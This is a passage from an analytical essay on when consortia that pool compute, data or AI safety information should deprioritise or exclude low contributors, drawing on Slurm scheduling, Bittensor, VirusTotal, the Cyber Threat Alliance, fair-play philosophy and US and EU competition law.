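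Fair-share scheduling has a similar effect without excluding anyone. The scheduler, which is the program that decides whose job runs next, favours members that have recently used less than their share. Slurm, a scheduler common on large clusters, has a classic formula for this:

priority = 2^(−U/S)

Here S is the member's assigned share of the cluster and U is its share of recent use. A member that has used nothing gets a priority of 1, and one that has used exactly its assigned share gets 0.5. Suppose three companies lend 32 processors each and the university lends 4.

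| Member | Recent use | Priority if shares follow contributions | Priority if shares are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 48% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Company B | 32% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Company C | 8% | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| University | 12% | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The university waits behind everyone if shares follow contributions, but only behind company C if shares are equal. The consortium can't use the formula to decide which is right, because a free-rider that lent 4 processors out of 1,000 would get the same priority as the university. But the university's only penalty is a wait, and old use counts for less over time. If recorded use halves every week, two weeks without jobs would cut the university's recorded use from 12 to 3 per cent and raise the lower of its two priorities from 0.13 to about 0.6.

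A consortium that can lower a member's priority should exclude members less readily. In the worked example with 10 free-riders among 100 members, the best cutoff for exclusion was 28.5 when excluding an honest member was as harmful as keeping a free-rider. Suppose lower priority does an honest member a fifth of the harm of exclusion and prevents nine-tenths of the harm a free-rider does. By the same rule, the consortium should lower a member's priority below a score of about 40 and exclude it only below about 13. Around 8 honest members would then have to wait longer, but the chance of excluding any of the 90 honest members would be less than 1 in 10. The total harm from errors would fall by almost a third.

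Lower priority is a weaker deterrent, though, because a free-rider can still use idle machines. That does little harm until members notice that they can get plenty of computing time without lending anything. If they then withdraw their own machines, the idle time disappears. A consortium could prevent this by guaranteeing some time only to contributors, which would give members with urgent jobs a reason to contribute.

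### How open training networks drop participants

Some networks let anyone with suitable hardware join, so they can't rely on membership agreements. Bittensor, which pays participants in a cryptocurrency for AI work, is divided into subnets, each with its own task. In a typical subnet, miners do the work and validators score it, and the scores determine what each miner earns. When a subnet is full and someone new registers, the lowest-earning miner loses its place, unless it is still in the "immunity period" given to new miners.

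This ranked cutoff applies only when somebody wants the place, so even a poor performer can stay if nobody is waiting. With 200 places, ten arrivals a day would replace 5 per cent of the miners daily, even if every miner were honest. The immunity period protects a newcomer while it builds a record, and a registration fee makes it costly to return repeatedly under new names.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system for scoring participants who train a language model together on Bittensor. Validators first run quick checks, such as whether a participant's update arrived on time and whether its copy of the model is in sync with the others. They then measure the model's loss before and after applying a participant's update. A rating system like those used for multiplayer games turns repeated comparisons into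 a running score, so one bad round needn't ruin a participant's score.

Gauntlet also checks for copying. It assigns each participant a different portion of the training text and tests whether the participant's update improves the model more on that portion than on randomly chosen text. An honest update should do so, but a copied one usually won't. Lidin and colleagues used the system to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters without controlling who joined.

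A consortium that pools machines could borrow Gauntlet's copying check, but Gauntlet's scoring would suit a data consortium less well. Its participants train on portions of a common text collection, so honest updates should be fairly similar. The hospital's rare scans might again earn no credit if the test used ordinary scans. Losing a place on Bittensor also differs from being excluded from a consortium, since a miner mainly loses income.

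### Data can be copied but not always replaced

In a data pool, a free-rider harms the other members only indirectly. They may contribute less, and a competitor gets the model without contributing its share. The second harm depends on who the members are. A free-riding hospital in another country may take no patients from the hospitals that contributed, while a free-riding drug company could use the model to beat a contributor to a patent.

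Wrongly excluding a member can do lasting damage to the pool. If the consortium removes a hospital with 5,000 ordinary scans, others can probably make up the loss. If it removes the only hospital with scans of a rare disease, the next version of the model may fail to recognise that disease, leaving patients at every member hospital worse off. The cutoff should therefore be lower for data than for a crowded cluster, and lower still for a member whose data nobody else can supply. The consortium should at least run the rare-case test described earlier before it excludes a member.

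British lenders have long pooled records of customers' borrowing through credit reference agencies, under an industry code called the Principles of Reciprocity. The code sets a contribution rule without a numerical cutoff. A lender receives the same level of data that it supplies, and it should supply all the data it has at that level. A lender that reports only defaults, for example, sees only other lenders' default records. A small lender can meet this rule as easily as a large bank, because the rule depends on the kind of data and the share supplied, not the total amount. The code also restricts the records to uses such as checking creditworthiness and preventing fraud, which limits how much a rival can gain from them.

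Credit records come in standard formats, and lenders have similar kinds of data to exchange. It is harder to match each member's access to its contributions when members share a trained model, because the model mixes everyone's data together. A coordinator could still give a member an older or less accurate version.

### Paying for accurate reports

A member can meet any minimum and still send less than it knows. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, study this problem among banks that train a shared model to detect money laundering. Each bank sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts, so the banks can detect more together. But reporting a strong suspicion may reveal a bank's methods to competitors and leads to an investigation, which costs the bank money. A bank therefore gains by understating its suspicions and relying on the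 others.

Their proposed scheme gives each bank credit once investigators have established whether a payment was criminal. One version of the score is

1 − (reported probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a criminal payment and 0 for a lawful one. Suppose a bank believes there is a 70 per cent chance that a payment is criminal. If it reports 70 per cent, its expected score is 0.79. If it tones this down to 56 per cent, its expected score falls to about 0.77. Exaggerating to 84 per cent costs it the same amount. Scoring rules with this property, where an honest probability always has the highest expected score, are called strictly proper.

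The scheme multiplies the score by the harm at stake and adds credit for each period before the outcome was known, so a bank earns more by raising a well-founded suspicion early. More credit brings lower regulatory penalties and better access to the shared model, but a bank never has to leave because of its score.

Ni and colleagues use a calibrated simulation to estimate welfare under different rules, as a percentage of the welfare an ideal planner with all the information could achieve.

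| Rule | Welfare, compared with the ideal |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 54% |
| Mandatory sharing without the credit scheme | 56% |
| Sharing with the credit scheme | 87% |

They also find that voluntary sharing without suitable incentives can be worse than no sharing. If competition is intense enough, banks understate so much that the shared model is less accurate than their own models, and they still pay the costs of taking part.

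A separate simulation of detection, using 1.4 million artificial transactions divided among seven markets, had less dramatic results. Models trained alone missed 21.9 per cent of criminal payments. A shared model missed 10.4 per cent when banks reported truthfully and 19.8 per cent when the researchers weakened every bank's update by a fifth, so even understated reports were better than none here. Truthful reports also doubled false alarms compared with training alone, from 2.8 to 5.7 per cent of lawful payments. If 1 per cent of 100,000 payments were criminal, truthful reporting would catch about 115 more criminal payments than training alone and raise roughly 2,900 more false alarms. The researchers imposed the understatement themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how banks would behave under the scheme.

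Their analysis of who contributes most is also useful for setting a cutoff. If the value of each link between banks simply adds to the total, a bank's Shapley value is proportional to the total weight of its links with other banks, whatever its size. If all links have equal weight, a large bank with a million payments among its own customers and 10,000 to other banks would be worth half as much to the group as a small bank with 20,000 payments, all to other banks. A cutoff based on total records would exclude the small bank, even though it contributes more. The result suits crimes that cross from one firm to another, but it would give the hospital no credit for its rare scans, which are valuable even though they have no link to anyone else's.

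Applying the credit scheme to AI incidents would be difficult. The scheme requires that the chance of learning the truth doesn't depend on a firm's own report, and this condition fails for a near miss that only one firm saw. It also needs to score reports that turn out to be false alarms. Ni and colleagues describe banks receiving credit when investigators confirm a crime, but if only confirmed crimes earned credit, a bank would do best to report a 100 per cent chance of crime in every case. The proof works best with many members, none of them dominant, whereas the Frontier Model Forum had six in 2025.

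### Whether free-riders should get urgent warnings

Suppose a developer in a safety exchange finds that a simple input makes several companies' models help with a cyberattack. One of those companies has never shared anything. There is a reasonable argument for warning it anyway:

1. Sending the warning to one more company costs little.
2. If that company doesn't know about the flaw, people outside the consortium may get hurt.
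3. Withholding the warning would do little to deter free-riding.
4. The consortium should therefore send urgent warnings to every member that needs them, including free-riders.

The argument changes the error-cost rule, because leaving a company uninformed can hurt its users whether or not the company is a free-rider. Let H be this harm to outsiders, and let E and R now cover only harm to members. Withholding is worthwhile when

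pR > (1 − p)E + H, or equivalently p > (E + H)/(E + R).

If E and R are equal and H is half as large, the consortium has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the company is a free-rider before it withholds the warning. If H is at least as large as R, no cutoff on contributions makes sense, because the consortium shouldn't withhold the warning even when it is certain.

**Leak risk from one more recipient.** Copying a warning takes almost no effort, but each recipient might leak it. If every recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a warning, the chance of at least one leak would be 6 per cent with six recipients and 70 per cent with 120, about the size of the alliance behind SAFE. One more recipient would add 0.9 percentage points in the small group and 0.3 in the large one. Leak risk is therefore a more serious objection to adding a recipient in a small, closed exchange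 than in one that has already told a hundred companies.

Leaks can do harm quickly. In *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), a Palo Alto Networks podcast, the company's Michael Sikorski says that other attackers typically begin copying a published method within 48 to 72 hours. Sikorski sits on the board of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which competing security firms exchange information. Its members tell one another about research under embargo before publication so that they can prepare their defences.

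But a member that contributes little may still keep secrets well, so the consortium should judge confidentiality separately from contribution. It should withhold sensitive warnings from members that have broken confidentiality, however much they contribute.

It can also leave out details that attackers would want. Michael Daniel, the Alliance's president, told a conference that it is useful to know a software patch is needed, even without the technical data behind it, according to SC Media's *For threat sharing to work, fewer organizations should do it* (2021). This may not work for a jailbreak, where describing the flaw can be enough to reproduce it. Biological risks are harder still. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, notes that the relevant threat information is highly sensitive and that government and industry have no established way to share it.

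A warning might also help a competitor. *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (Daniel, 2025) argues that security firms compete mainly on how they analyse and act on information, so they lose little by sharing raw data. Daniel runs a sharing organisation, and some firms have disagreed, as the VirusTotal dispute described below shows.

**Whether ignorance hurts outsiders** depends on whether the company already knows about the problem and can do something about it. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) reports that many members found 40 to 50 per cent of the data they received was new to them. One shared sample let a member build protections in time to stop attacks on 29 organisations. These are a founding member's own figures from the Alliance's early days, but they show how much one item can matter.

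They also suggest that over half the shared data was not new to those members. Daniel argued at the same conference that most organisations can't make good use of technical threat data. A free-rider that neglects its own monitoring may also neglect warnings. But the consortium will rarely know in advance whether an AI company with a model in public use will do so, and the people at risk didn't choose the company's level of effort.

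Threatening to withhold urgent safety warnings is unlikely to make a company contribute more, because such warnings are rare and unpredictable. The threat may not be believable either, since carrying it out would require the other members to stand by while a known flaw endangered the public. A member with nothing to report couldn't respond to the threat by contributing more.

Still, free warnings weaken the threat of exclusion. In the four-member game, a cutoff of about 31 was enough to deter free-riding with one-round exclusions. If warnings make up a fifth of what an excluded member would otherwise lose, the cutoff has to rise to about 37.5, which would exclude 6.7 per cent of honest members each time instead of 2.7 per cent. With two-round exclusions, it would only have to rise from about 20 to about 23. If warnings make up more than about 27 per cent of the loss, no cutoff deters free-riding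 with one-round exclusions.

Members may also become less willing to report what they find if free-riders benefit from it. The consortium therefore has to reserve something valuable for contributors, and VirusTotal provides some evidence that this can work.

### What happened when VirusTotal required contributions

Google's scanning service VirusTotal received about 400,000 files a day in 2016. Antivirus companies supplied scanners and received new malware samples in return. Some newer security companies used those scanners' verdicts without adding scanners of their own. On 4 May, VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) announced that a scanning company would have to add its own scanner to the public service to receive the verdicts through VirusTotal's paid connection. New scanners would also need certification or independent tests.

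Older companies had pressed for the change, according to *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016), a Reuters report carried by Arab News. Such pressure from established rivals can raise competition law problems. The head of AV-TEST, a testing firm, predicted that companies without access would detect less malware. Executives on both sides said some companies had relied on the database completely.

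Four of the companies in the dispute later became contributors, as VirusTotal's announcements from 2016, March 2017 and July 2017 record.

| Company | Position in May 2016 | Began contributing | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Negotiating, not yet cut off | August 2016 | A machine-learning scanner |
| Palo Alto Networks | Said it didn't rely on others' verdicts | March 2017 | A scanner built specially for VirusTotal |
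| SentinelOne | Cut off against its will | March 2017 | The machine-learning part of its product |
| Cylance | Had given up access two weeks earlier | July 2017 | Its scanner |

All four were contributing within 14 months, as VirusTotal wanted, but it is less clear whether losing access was the reason. Cylance's chief executive told Menn (2016), in *CrowdStrike, other cybersecurity firms integrating industry cooperative*, that leaving had not affected the company at all, and Cylance joined anyway the next year. Contributing also let a company show off its scanner. There was no comparable group that kept its access, and the companies' statements about the effects on their customers were partly marketing. The reports include no detection rates from before and after the rule.

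SentinelOne's case is the most instructive for a consortium. Its chief executive said the company had been willing to contribute, but VirusTotal had no way to accept a product that detected suspicious behaviour by running programs. On this account, SentinelOne was a legitimate low contributor excluded because of the form its work took. It also called the rule a "non-event", though, so its complaint may be overstated. Ten months later it contributed a part of its product that could judge a file without running it. CrowdStrike had also needed discussions with VirusTotal to make their systems compatible. If VirusTotal had settled which forms of contribution it would accept before cutting anyone off, it might have got the same scanners without the gap in access.

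The exclusion was also partial, because companies lost only the other scanners' opinions about files. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told customers that it could still get every file sample, and Cylance said the same of outsiders generally. The episode therefore modestly supports withholding detailed analysis as an incentive, but it gives no evidence that a consortium also has to withhold urgent warnings.

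### Warnings for all and details for contributors

A safety exchange could make a similar split. Every member would get short warnings that identify the affected systems, the danger and the immediate remedy. Contributors would also get the full set of test inputs, the technical analysis and a chance to question the company that found the flaw.

FS-ISAC, which shares threat information among financial firms, already separates critical warnings from more detailed information, though not according to contribution. Under its *Operating Rules*, US banks and credit unions with assets below $1 billion may choose to receive only information that is critical to the sector. Full members get more, depending on their tier, but submitting information is voluntary at every tier. Restrictions on passing information along still apply after a member leaves. The example shows that a separate stream of critical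 warnings is practical, but not whether reserving detail for contributors would produce more reports.

Members shouldn't decide alone which reports are urgent, because a company could label a serious flaw as routine detail to keep it from a rival. Consortium staff could apply a simple test, such as whether another developer's users are likely to be at risk before the information becomes public. The staff should also send a free-rider the technical details if it can't fix the problem without them.

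FS-ISAC hides the source of its alerts from other members unless the source agrees to be named. A consortium could do the same and still let its staff count each member's reports. That would help a company that wants credit for disclosing an embarrassing incident but doesn't want competitors to know who reported it.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum

The Cyber Threat Alliance has gone further and made contribution a condition of access. Daniel told Computerworld Australia in 2017 that members had to earn at least 10,000 points a day (*Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share*). A new observable, such as the address of a malicious server, earned 5 points. Each piece of context, such as the group behind an attack or the industry it targeted, earned 10.

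A member could reach the minimum with 2,000 bare observables a day, or with 286 if each came with three pieces of context. Rewarding context gives members less reason to forward raw logs, but a company could still raise its score by adding careless guesses about who was responsible. The Alliance planned to refine the scoring as it learned what members found useful.

The 2017 figures are probably out of date. Jenkins (2022), then the Alliance's chief analytic officer, says in *Threat Intelligence Sharing in Practice* that an algorithm rewards timely sharing and context, and that members above a threshold can see all the shared data. SOCRadar (2024), a company that had just joined, says the minimum was weekly by late 2024. Neither source gives a number for the cutoff. In 2025, Sikorski still described points as the way to "stay in the club".

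Honest members whose contributions vary are much less likely to miss a weekly minimum than a daily one. Suppose a member averages 15,000 points a day, with a standard deviation of 5,000, and its daily totals are independent. It would miss a daily minimum of 10,000 on at least one day in 70 per cent of weeks, but would miss a weekly minimum of 70,000 in only about 0.4 per cent.

The rule addresses a complaint about unequal sharing. Palo Alto Networks wrote in 2017 that large companies usually supply most of the information in such groups, while smaller ones take more than they give, which breeds resentment. But a common minimum works in the Alliance partly because its members are security companies that see new attacks all the time. Jenkins acknowledges that even they can't share everything, because customers may forbid it and some incidents leave no useful indicators. None of these accounts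 gives the number of members that have missed the minimum or lost access, so it's hard to tell how much of the sharing is due to the rule.

An AI safety exchange could set a similar minimum for what members can produce regularly, such as results from an agreed set of tests. It shouldn't set one for serious incidents, because a quota would tempt careful companies to report trivial incidents. It would be better to require the evidence of monitoring suggested earlier, along with a prompt report when a serious incident does happen.

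The conditions below would move a contribution cutoff up or down for each resource.

| Resource | Raises the cutoff | Lowers the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A long queue; free-riders displacing urgent jobs | Idle machines; the option of lower priority |
| Data | Close competitors among the members; data that others can replace | Rare cases from a single source; unlike data that make scores unreliable |
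| Detailed safety information | Members holding back because others give nothing; steady work that everyone can report | Few incidents; contributions in a form the exchange can't accept |
| Urgent safety warnings | Little danger to outsiders, so that H is well below R | Serious danger to outsiders; no contribution cutoff at all once H reaches R |

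## Justifying a cutoff to the members it excludes

Even a cutoff that suits its resource will exclude some members that did nothing wrong, and they can reasonably ask why they should accept it. The consortium might answer that free-riding is unfair to contributors, that the pool does more good with the rule, or that all members agreed to the rule when they joined. None of these answers alone justifies a false exclusion.

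### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955) that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed the idea in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), adding that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. Applied to a consortium, the argument runs:

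1. The consortium's rules are fair, and its benefits depend on most members contributing at some cost to themselves.
2. A member that accepts those benefits owes its share of the contributions.
3. This member accepted the benefits, could have contributed its share, and chose not to.
4. The others may stop sharing with a member that refuses to contribute its share.
5. They may therefore exclude this member.

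Robert Nozick argues against the second premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. You have enjoyed listening but never agreed to take a turn. Nozick thinks you have no duty to give up a day when your turn comes, because people can't put you in their debt just by giving you something you didn't ask for.

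The objection is weaker against a consortium, whose members applied to join and can leave. Exclusion also just ends a benefit, whereas Nozick's neighbours demand a day's work. But he still has a point if the consortium adds services later. A university that joined for computing time might start receiving security reports it never wanted, and then be told to contribute more in return.

Garrett Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) argues that free-riding can be wrong even when you didn't seek the benefit, because you claim a privilege for yourself while relying on others to contribute. This holds only if the scheme leaves you better off after you contribute your share and you have no legitimate moral objection to it. A general practice of paying for such benefits must also not leave practically everyone worse off, as it might if any stranger could do you a small favour and send a bill. If the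 university gains 2 units from the security reports but would give up 5 to make its extra contribution, it does nothing wrong by declining to contribute.

If a consortium excludes an honest member by mistake, fair play gives no reason for the exclusion, because the third premise is false. The member didn't treat anyone unfairly, even if the consortium's error was excusable.

The third premise also fails for a member that couldn't have given more, provided that its "share" takes account of its capacity. If a consortium instead required 20 processors from every member, the university with eight couldn't meet the requirement. That isn't free-riding, and the consortium shouldn't accuse the university of unfairness.

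### Efficiency

Another justification looks at the rule's total effects:

1. A consortium should adopt the rule that does the most good overall, counting harm to excluded members and to outsiders.
2. Having this cutoff does more good than having none.
3. No available alternative, such as lower priority or a better measure, does more good.
4. The consortium should therefore adopt this cutoff.

This justification can cover false exclusions because it accounts for their harm in advance. But if a cutoff deters all free-riding, the only members it excludes are honest ones who were unlucky. They suffer so that everyone else keeps contributing, and they may object to being used in this way.

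One reply is that even an unlucky member may do better with the cutoff than without it. Suppose that, in the four-member game with a cutoff of 31 and one-round exclusions, one member contributes as much as the others but has the rare-disease hospital's 39 per cent chance of exclusion at each review. It would average about 17 units a round, counting the rounds it misses. It would get 10 if there were no cutoff and everyone withheld.

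That is a good reply to a member that wants no cutoff at all, but a poor one to a member that wants a better measure. If the consortium tested the hospital's data on rare cases and so cut its risk to the usual 2.7 per cent, the hospital would average about 19.4. The third premise would then be false for the original rule, unless the extra testing cost more than it was worth.

Efficiency can also justify excluding a member that gave all it reasonably could, but this is not really an argument for a contribution cutoff, because it supports removing any member whose use displaces more valuable work, whatever that member contributes. Excluding the small university from a full cluster frees the 8 processors it uses beyond those it lends, which raises the total benefit if other members' work is more valuable. The same reasoning would count against a company that lends 100 processors and uses 150.

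Once the consortium discovers that it has excluded an honest member, readmitting that member is usually the efficient choice. Readmission needn't weaken deterrence, because the consortium can require evidence that a free-rider would find hard to produce.

### Consent

A consortium might instead point to the membership agreement:

1. The member knew the rule and its likely effects before joining.
2. It could have declined to join without giving up something it needed.
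3. It agreed to the rule, including the risk of mistakes.
4. The consortium applied the rule as written.
5. The member therefore has no ground for complaint.

David Hume questioned arguments of this kind in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He compared citizens who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country with a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can escape the captain's authority only by leaping into the sea, so his staying on board is little evidence that he consents to it.

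Companies that sign agreements with lawyers present are in a better position than Hume's passenger, but how much better depends on the resource. A laboratory that refuses a compute pool's terms may be able to rent machines elsewhere, but one that refuses a safety exchange's terms may have no other source for rivals' unpublished warnings.

Members can also accept unfair terms. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945), all members of the news agency had to consent to by-laws that let the membership expel any of them, without appeal, for any reason it thought sufficient.

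The first premise is often the weakest. Suppose a consortium tells applicants that the cutoff excludes 2.7 per cent of honest members a month. A typical honest member would have about a 28 per cent chance of falling below it at least once in 12 monthly reviews. For the hospital, the chance would be above 99 per cent. If the hospital was told only the average, it didn't knowingly accept its own risk.

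A member's consent can also become outdated when the rules change. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, a case the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985, an office-supply cooperative had barred members in 1974 from operating as both wholesalers and retailers. Pacific Stationery, a member since 1958, was both, but a grandfather clause let it stay. An AI consortium that raises its reputation cutoff could give existing members a transition period or let them leave on the old terms.

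Consent therefore justifies a false exclusion if the member understood its own risk and had a real alternative. It also justifies excluding a member that couldn't have contributed more, if that member knowingly agreed to a flat minimum. It doesn't justify excluding a hospital that joined with usable data and later lost the legal right to share it, unless the agreement dealt with that possibility.

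The best answer to a wrongly excluded member is that the rule left it better off than having no rule, that it knew its own risk of wrongful exclusion when it agreed to join, and that it has a fair chance to get the mistake corrected. For members that couldn't have given more, the rule should either take capacity into account or openly require the same contribution from everyone.

### Which standard people enforce when means are unequal

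These arguments do not settle what counts as a member's share. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) used laboratory games to study which contribution standards people enforce. They put players into groups of three and ran the games with and without the option to pay to punish other players. In some groups everyone was alike, while in others one player had twice as much money as the others or gained more from each pooled unit.

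Without punishment, contributions declined towards zero in every kind of group. With punishment, they rose, and players with different means or benefits gave different amounts. Reuben and Riedl's statistical analysis showed that players used punishment to enforce these differences. The differences matched ideas about fair contributions, but not the idea that everyone should earn the same amount.

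This is some evidence that people don't automatically apply a volume standard when they can see that some members have more. It is weaker evidence about a real consortium, where capacity is partly hidden and members compete outside the pool. The players also used fines, and people might choose a different standard when deciding whom to exclude.

A standard can seem fair and still drive rich members away. Suppose two members have 75 and 25 units, and the pool multiplies their contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally.

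| Standard | Rich member gives | Poor member gives | Rich member ends with | Poor member ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | 0 | 0 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Equal amounts | 25 | 25 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Equal share of capacity (all of it) | 75 | 25 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

If both members give equal amounts, each gains 15. The total is largest when both give everything, but then the rich member gains only 5 and the poor one gains 55. If they had started with 90 and 10 units instead, both would still end with 80, so the rich member would do better alone.

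It also matters which member uses resources more productively. Suppose the pool multiplies the rich member's units by 1.3 and the poor member's by 1.9. If both give everything, each ends with 72.5, so the rich member loses by taking part. If the multipliers are swapped, each ends with 87.5 and both gain.

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) analysed games of this kind in *Social Dilemmas among Unequals*. Their model predicts that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, but that some inequality in resources can help when players differ in productivity. In their experiment, total welfare was highest when the more productive players had more to give, and cooperation quickly broke down when they had less.

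The experiment tested whether players would keep cooperating, not which standard they thought fair. Still, it suggests that using share of capacity as a cutoff has limits. A consortium can reasonably ask a large company for more than it asks of a university, but it may lose the company if it demands the same percentage from both.

### Who gains from the choice of measure

Members that choose what a cutoff measures can exclude a rival without naming it. Suppose three large companies each own 10,000 processors and lend 200, while two small laboratories each own 80 and lend 40. If every member has one vote, the companies can outvote the laboratories and require each member to lend at least 100 processors. This would remove both laboratories, although they lend half of what they own. Requiring members to lend at least 10 per cent of their processors would instead remove the companies, which lend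 2 per cent.

The companies could defend their choice by pointing out that processors are easy to count. The laboratories also have an interest in their preferred measure, because it moves most of the burden onto the companies. A member's self-interest doesn't show that its proposal is wrong, but it does make a majority vote poor evidence that a measure is fair.

In the four-member game, each remaining member loses 5 units when an honest contributor is excluded. Purely self-interested members would therefore vote to exclude someone they knew was honest only if they expected to gain more than that elsewhere, for instance by weakening a competitor. But they might mistakenly believe the contributor was free-riding, so the vote alone doesn't prove a bad motive.

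Unequal votes make the problem worse. At the Associated Press, members got one extra vote for directors for every $25 of the agency's bonds they held. In 1942, 99 of the 1,247 members held more than half the bonds, and a lower court found that these votes controlled the choice of directors. The directors could fine or suspend members, who had no right to question the decision.

A consortium could reduce the conflict of interest by having independent staff propose the measure and publish which current members would fail under each option. It could also require approval from a majority of large members and a majority of small members, although either group could then block a reasonable change.

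### Competition law in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on anticompetitive agreements, prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs their good and bad effects on competition.

The *Associated Press* case was about keeping rivals out. The agency's directors could easily admit a newspaper that didn't compete with a member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote and had to pay 10 per cent of everything the agency had collected from members in the same field since October 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, that came to about $1.4 million. The applicant also had to give up any exclusive rights to other news services and share those services with the competing member if asked.

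The Supreme Court held that the Associated Press's admission by-laws violated the Sherman Act, even though newspapers could get news from other agencies and some competed without the Associated Press. The agency could still restrict admission, but the trial court's judgment, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, condemned rules that let members set admission conditions for their own competitors or consider how admission would affect competition.

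An AI consortium would risk a similar challenge if it required each new developer to match a tenth of everything its direct rivals had ever contributed. The requirement would grow every year and apply only to competitors, even though it might seem a fair condition for joining late.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* is closer to a cutoff because it concerned expulsion. In 1978 the cooperative, which had about 100 members, expelled Pacific without notice, explanation or a hearing. Pacific could still buy at the same prices but lost its share of the profits, which had been about $10,000 that year. Pacific argued that the members were punishing it for selling wholesale. The cooperative replied that Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership.

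The Court ruled that the legality of an expulsion under antitrust law doesn't depend on whether the procedure was fair. Courts should apply the rule of reason unless there is proof that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. The Court accepted that cooperatives need reasonable rules, but added that a pretext for hurting a rival "might be more troubling". It sent the case back without deciding whether Pacific's expulsion was lawful under the rule of reason.

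A small compute pool would probably have a strong defence under this test if its members could easily rent similar machines elsewhere. A safety exchange that included nearly every leading developer would have a weaker defence, because an expelled company might have nowhere else to get the same information. Passing the test wouldn't make an expulsion fair. The cooperative never gave Pacific a hearing, and antitrust law didn't require it to.

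In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks that most safety cooperation between AI companies, such as sharing incident reports and testing one another's models, would probably be lawful under antitrust law's rule of reason. An agreement to pause development is riskier because it restricts output. The larger worry is that uncertainty about the law discourages companies from cooperating at all.

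The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers some protection. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets a venture that notifies the authorities limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead suggests widening this law or copying a 2015 exemption that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. However, an exemption that lets rivals share warnings might not let them agree to stop sharing with one company.

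US guidance is also unsettled. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and on 23 February 2026 they asked for views on a replacement, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) notes that the agencies' questions cover information and data sharing. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, asked the agencies to address AI safety and security collaboration specifically. A consortium would benefit if the new guidance also covered removing members.

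### Access to shared data in the European Union

In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission deals more directly with shared data. It warns that a data pool can harm competition if the information is strategically important, the pool covers a large part of the market, and competitors can't get access or get it late. Fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory access criteria may reduce the concern.

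The Commission applied these ideas to Insurance Link, a database that Irish insurers used to detect fraudulent claims. The participating companies accounted for 98 per cent of the relevant market, according to the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Commission wants views on insurance pledges* reports the Commission's preliminary view that the trade association Insurance Ireland had "arbitrarily delayed, or in practice denied" access to the database.

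In 2022 the Commission accepted Insurance Ireland's promise to open the database to non-members and apply fair criteria. Reuters' *EU antitrust enforcers accept Irish insurers group's concessions* (2022) described this as averting a possible heavy fine. The final commitments, reproduced by WiredGov, separate access to the database from membership of the association and assign access requests to an operationally independent application officer. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission made no final finding that Insurance Ireland had broken the law.

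The separation may be the most useful part for an AI consortium, because a company could lose its vote or its committee seats while keeping access to data it needs to compete. But the example is about access for applicants, and a consortium might have better reasons for refusing access to a member with a long record of free-riding.

Competition law also complicates any allowance for capacity. To calculate what share of its capacity a member lends, someone has to know the member's total capacity. The European Union's note lists capacity as information that can be commercially sensitive when competitors exchange it. The European Commission suggests using a trustee, an independent party bound by confidentiality. A trustee could collect each member's figures, calculate the share, and tell the other members only whether that member passed.

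### How two information-sharing bodies remove members

Two cybersecurity bodies show how different removal procedures can be. CI-ISAC Australia serves owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CIISI-EU connects central banks, financial infrastructures and their critical suppliers. The table draws on CI-ISAC Australia's *CI-ISAC Operating Rules* (2026) and the Euro Cyber Resilience Board's *Cyber Information & Intelligence Sharing Initiative* (2020), the rulebook for CIISI-EU.

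| | CI-ISAC Australia | CIISI-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The complaint must list the rules and facts at issue; the accused member has a month to respond | The secretariat contacts the member and may give it a warning |
| Evidence | A mediator must state the facts and explain how they amount to a breach | The secretariat looks into the facts; if the problem continues, all sides can comment |
| Decision-maker | The board, which an arbitrator can advise to consider termination | A simple majority of members |
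| Appeal | An independent arbitrator, if the member appeals within 14 days | None in the complaint process |

CIISI-EU's process is better suited to a low score. The rulebook defines contributing as actively sharing information and taking part in calls and meetings. The secretariat can ask a member to improve its participation before anyone proposes removal, a graduated response of the kind described earlier. The definition sets no minimum, which accommodates a member with little to report but also makes it hard to know how much participation is enough.

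Its final vote offers much less protection. The members deciding the case may be competitors of the accused, and the secretariat is itself a member that serves for 18 months. A complainant can stay anonymous to the community, so the accused may have to answer an allegation without knowing who made it. The documents also conflict on whether the vote requires a majority of the *other* members or of *all* members, which in a group of ten could mean five votes or six.

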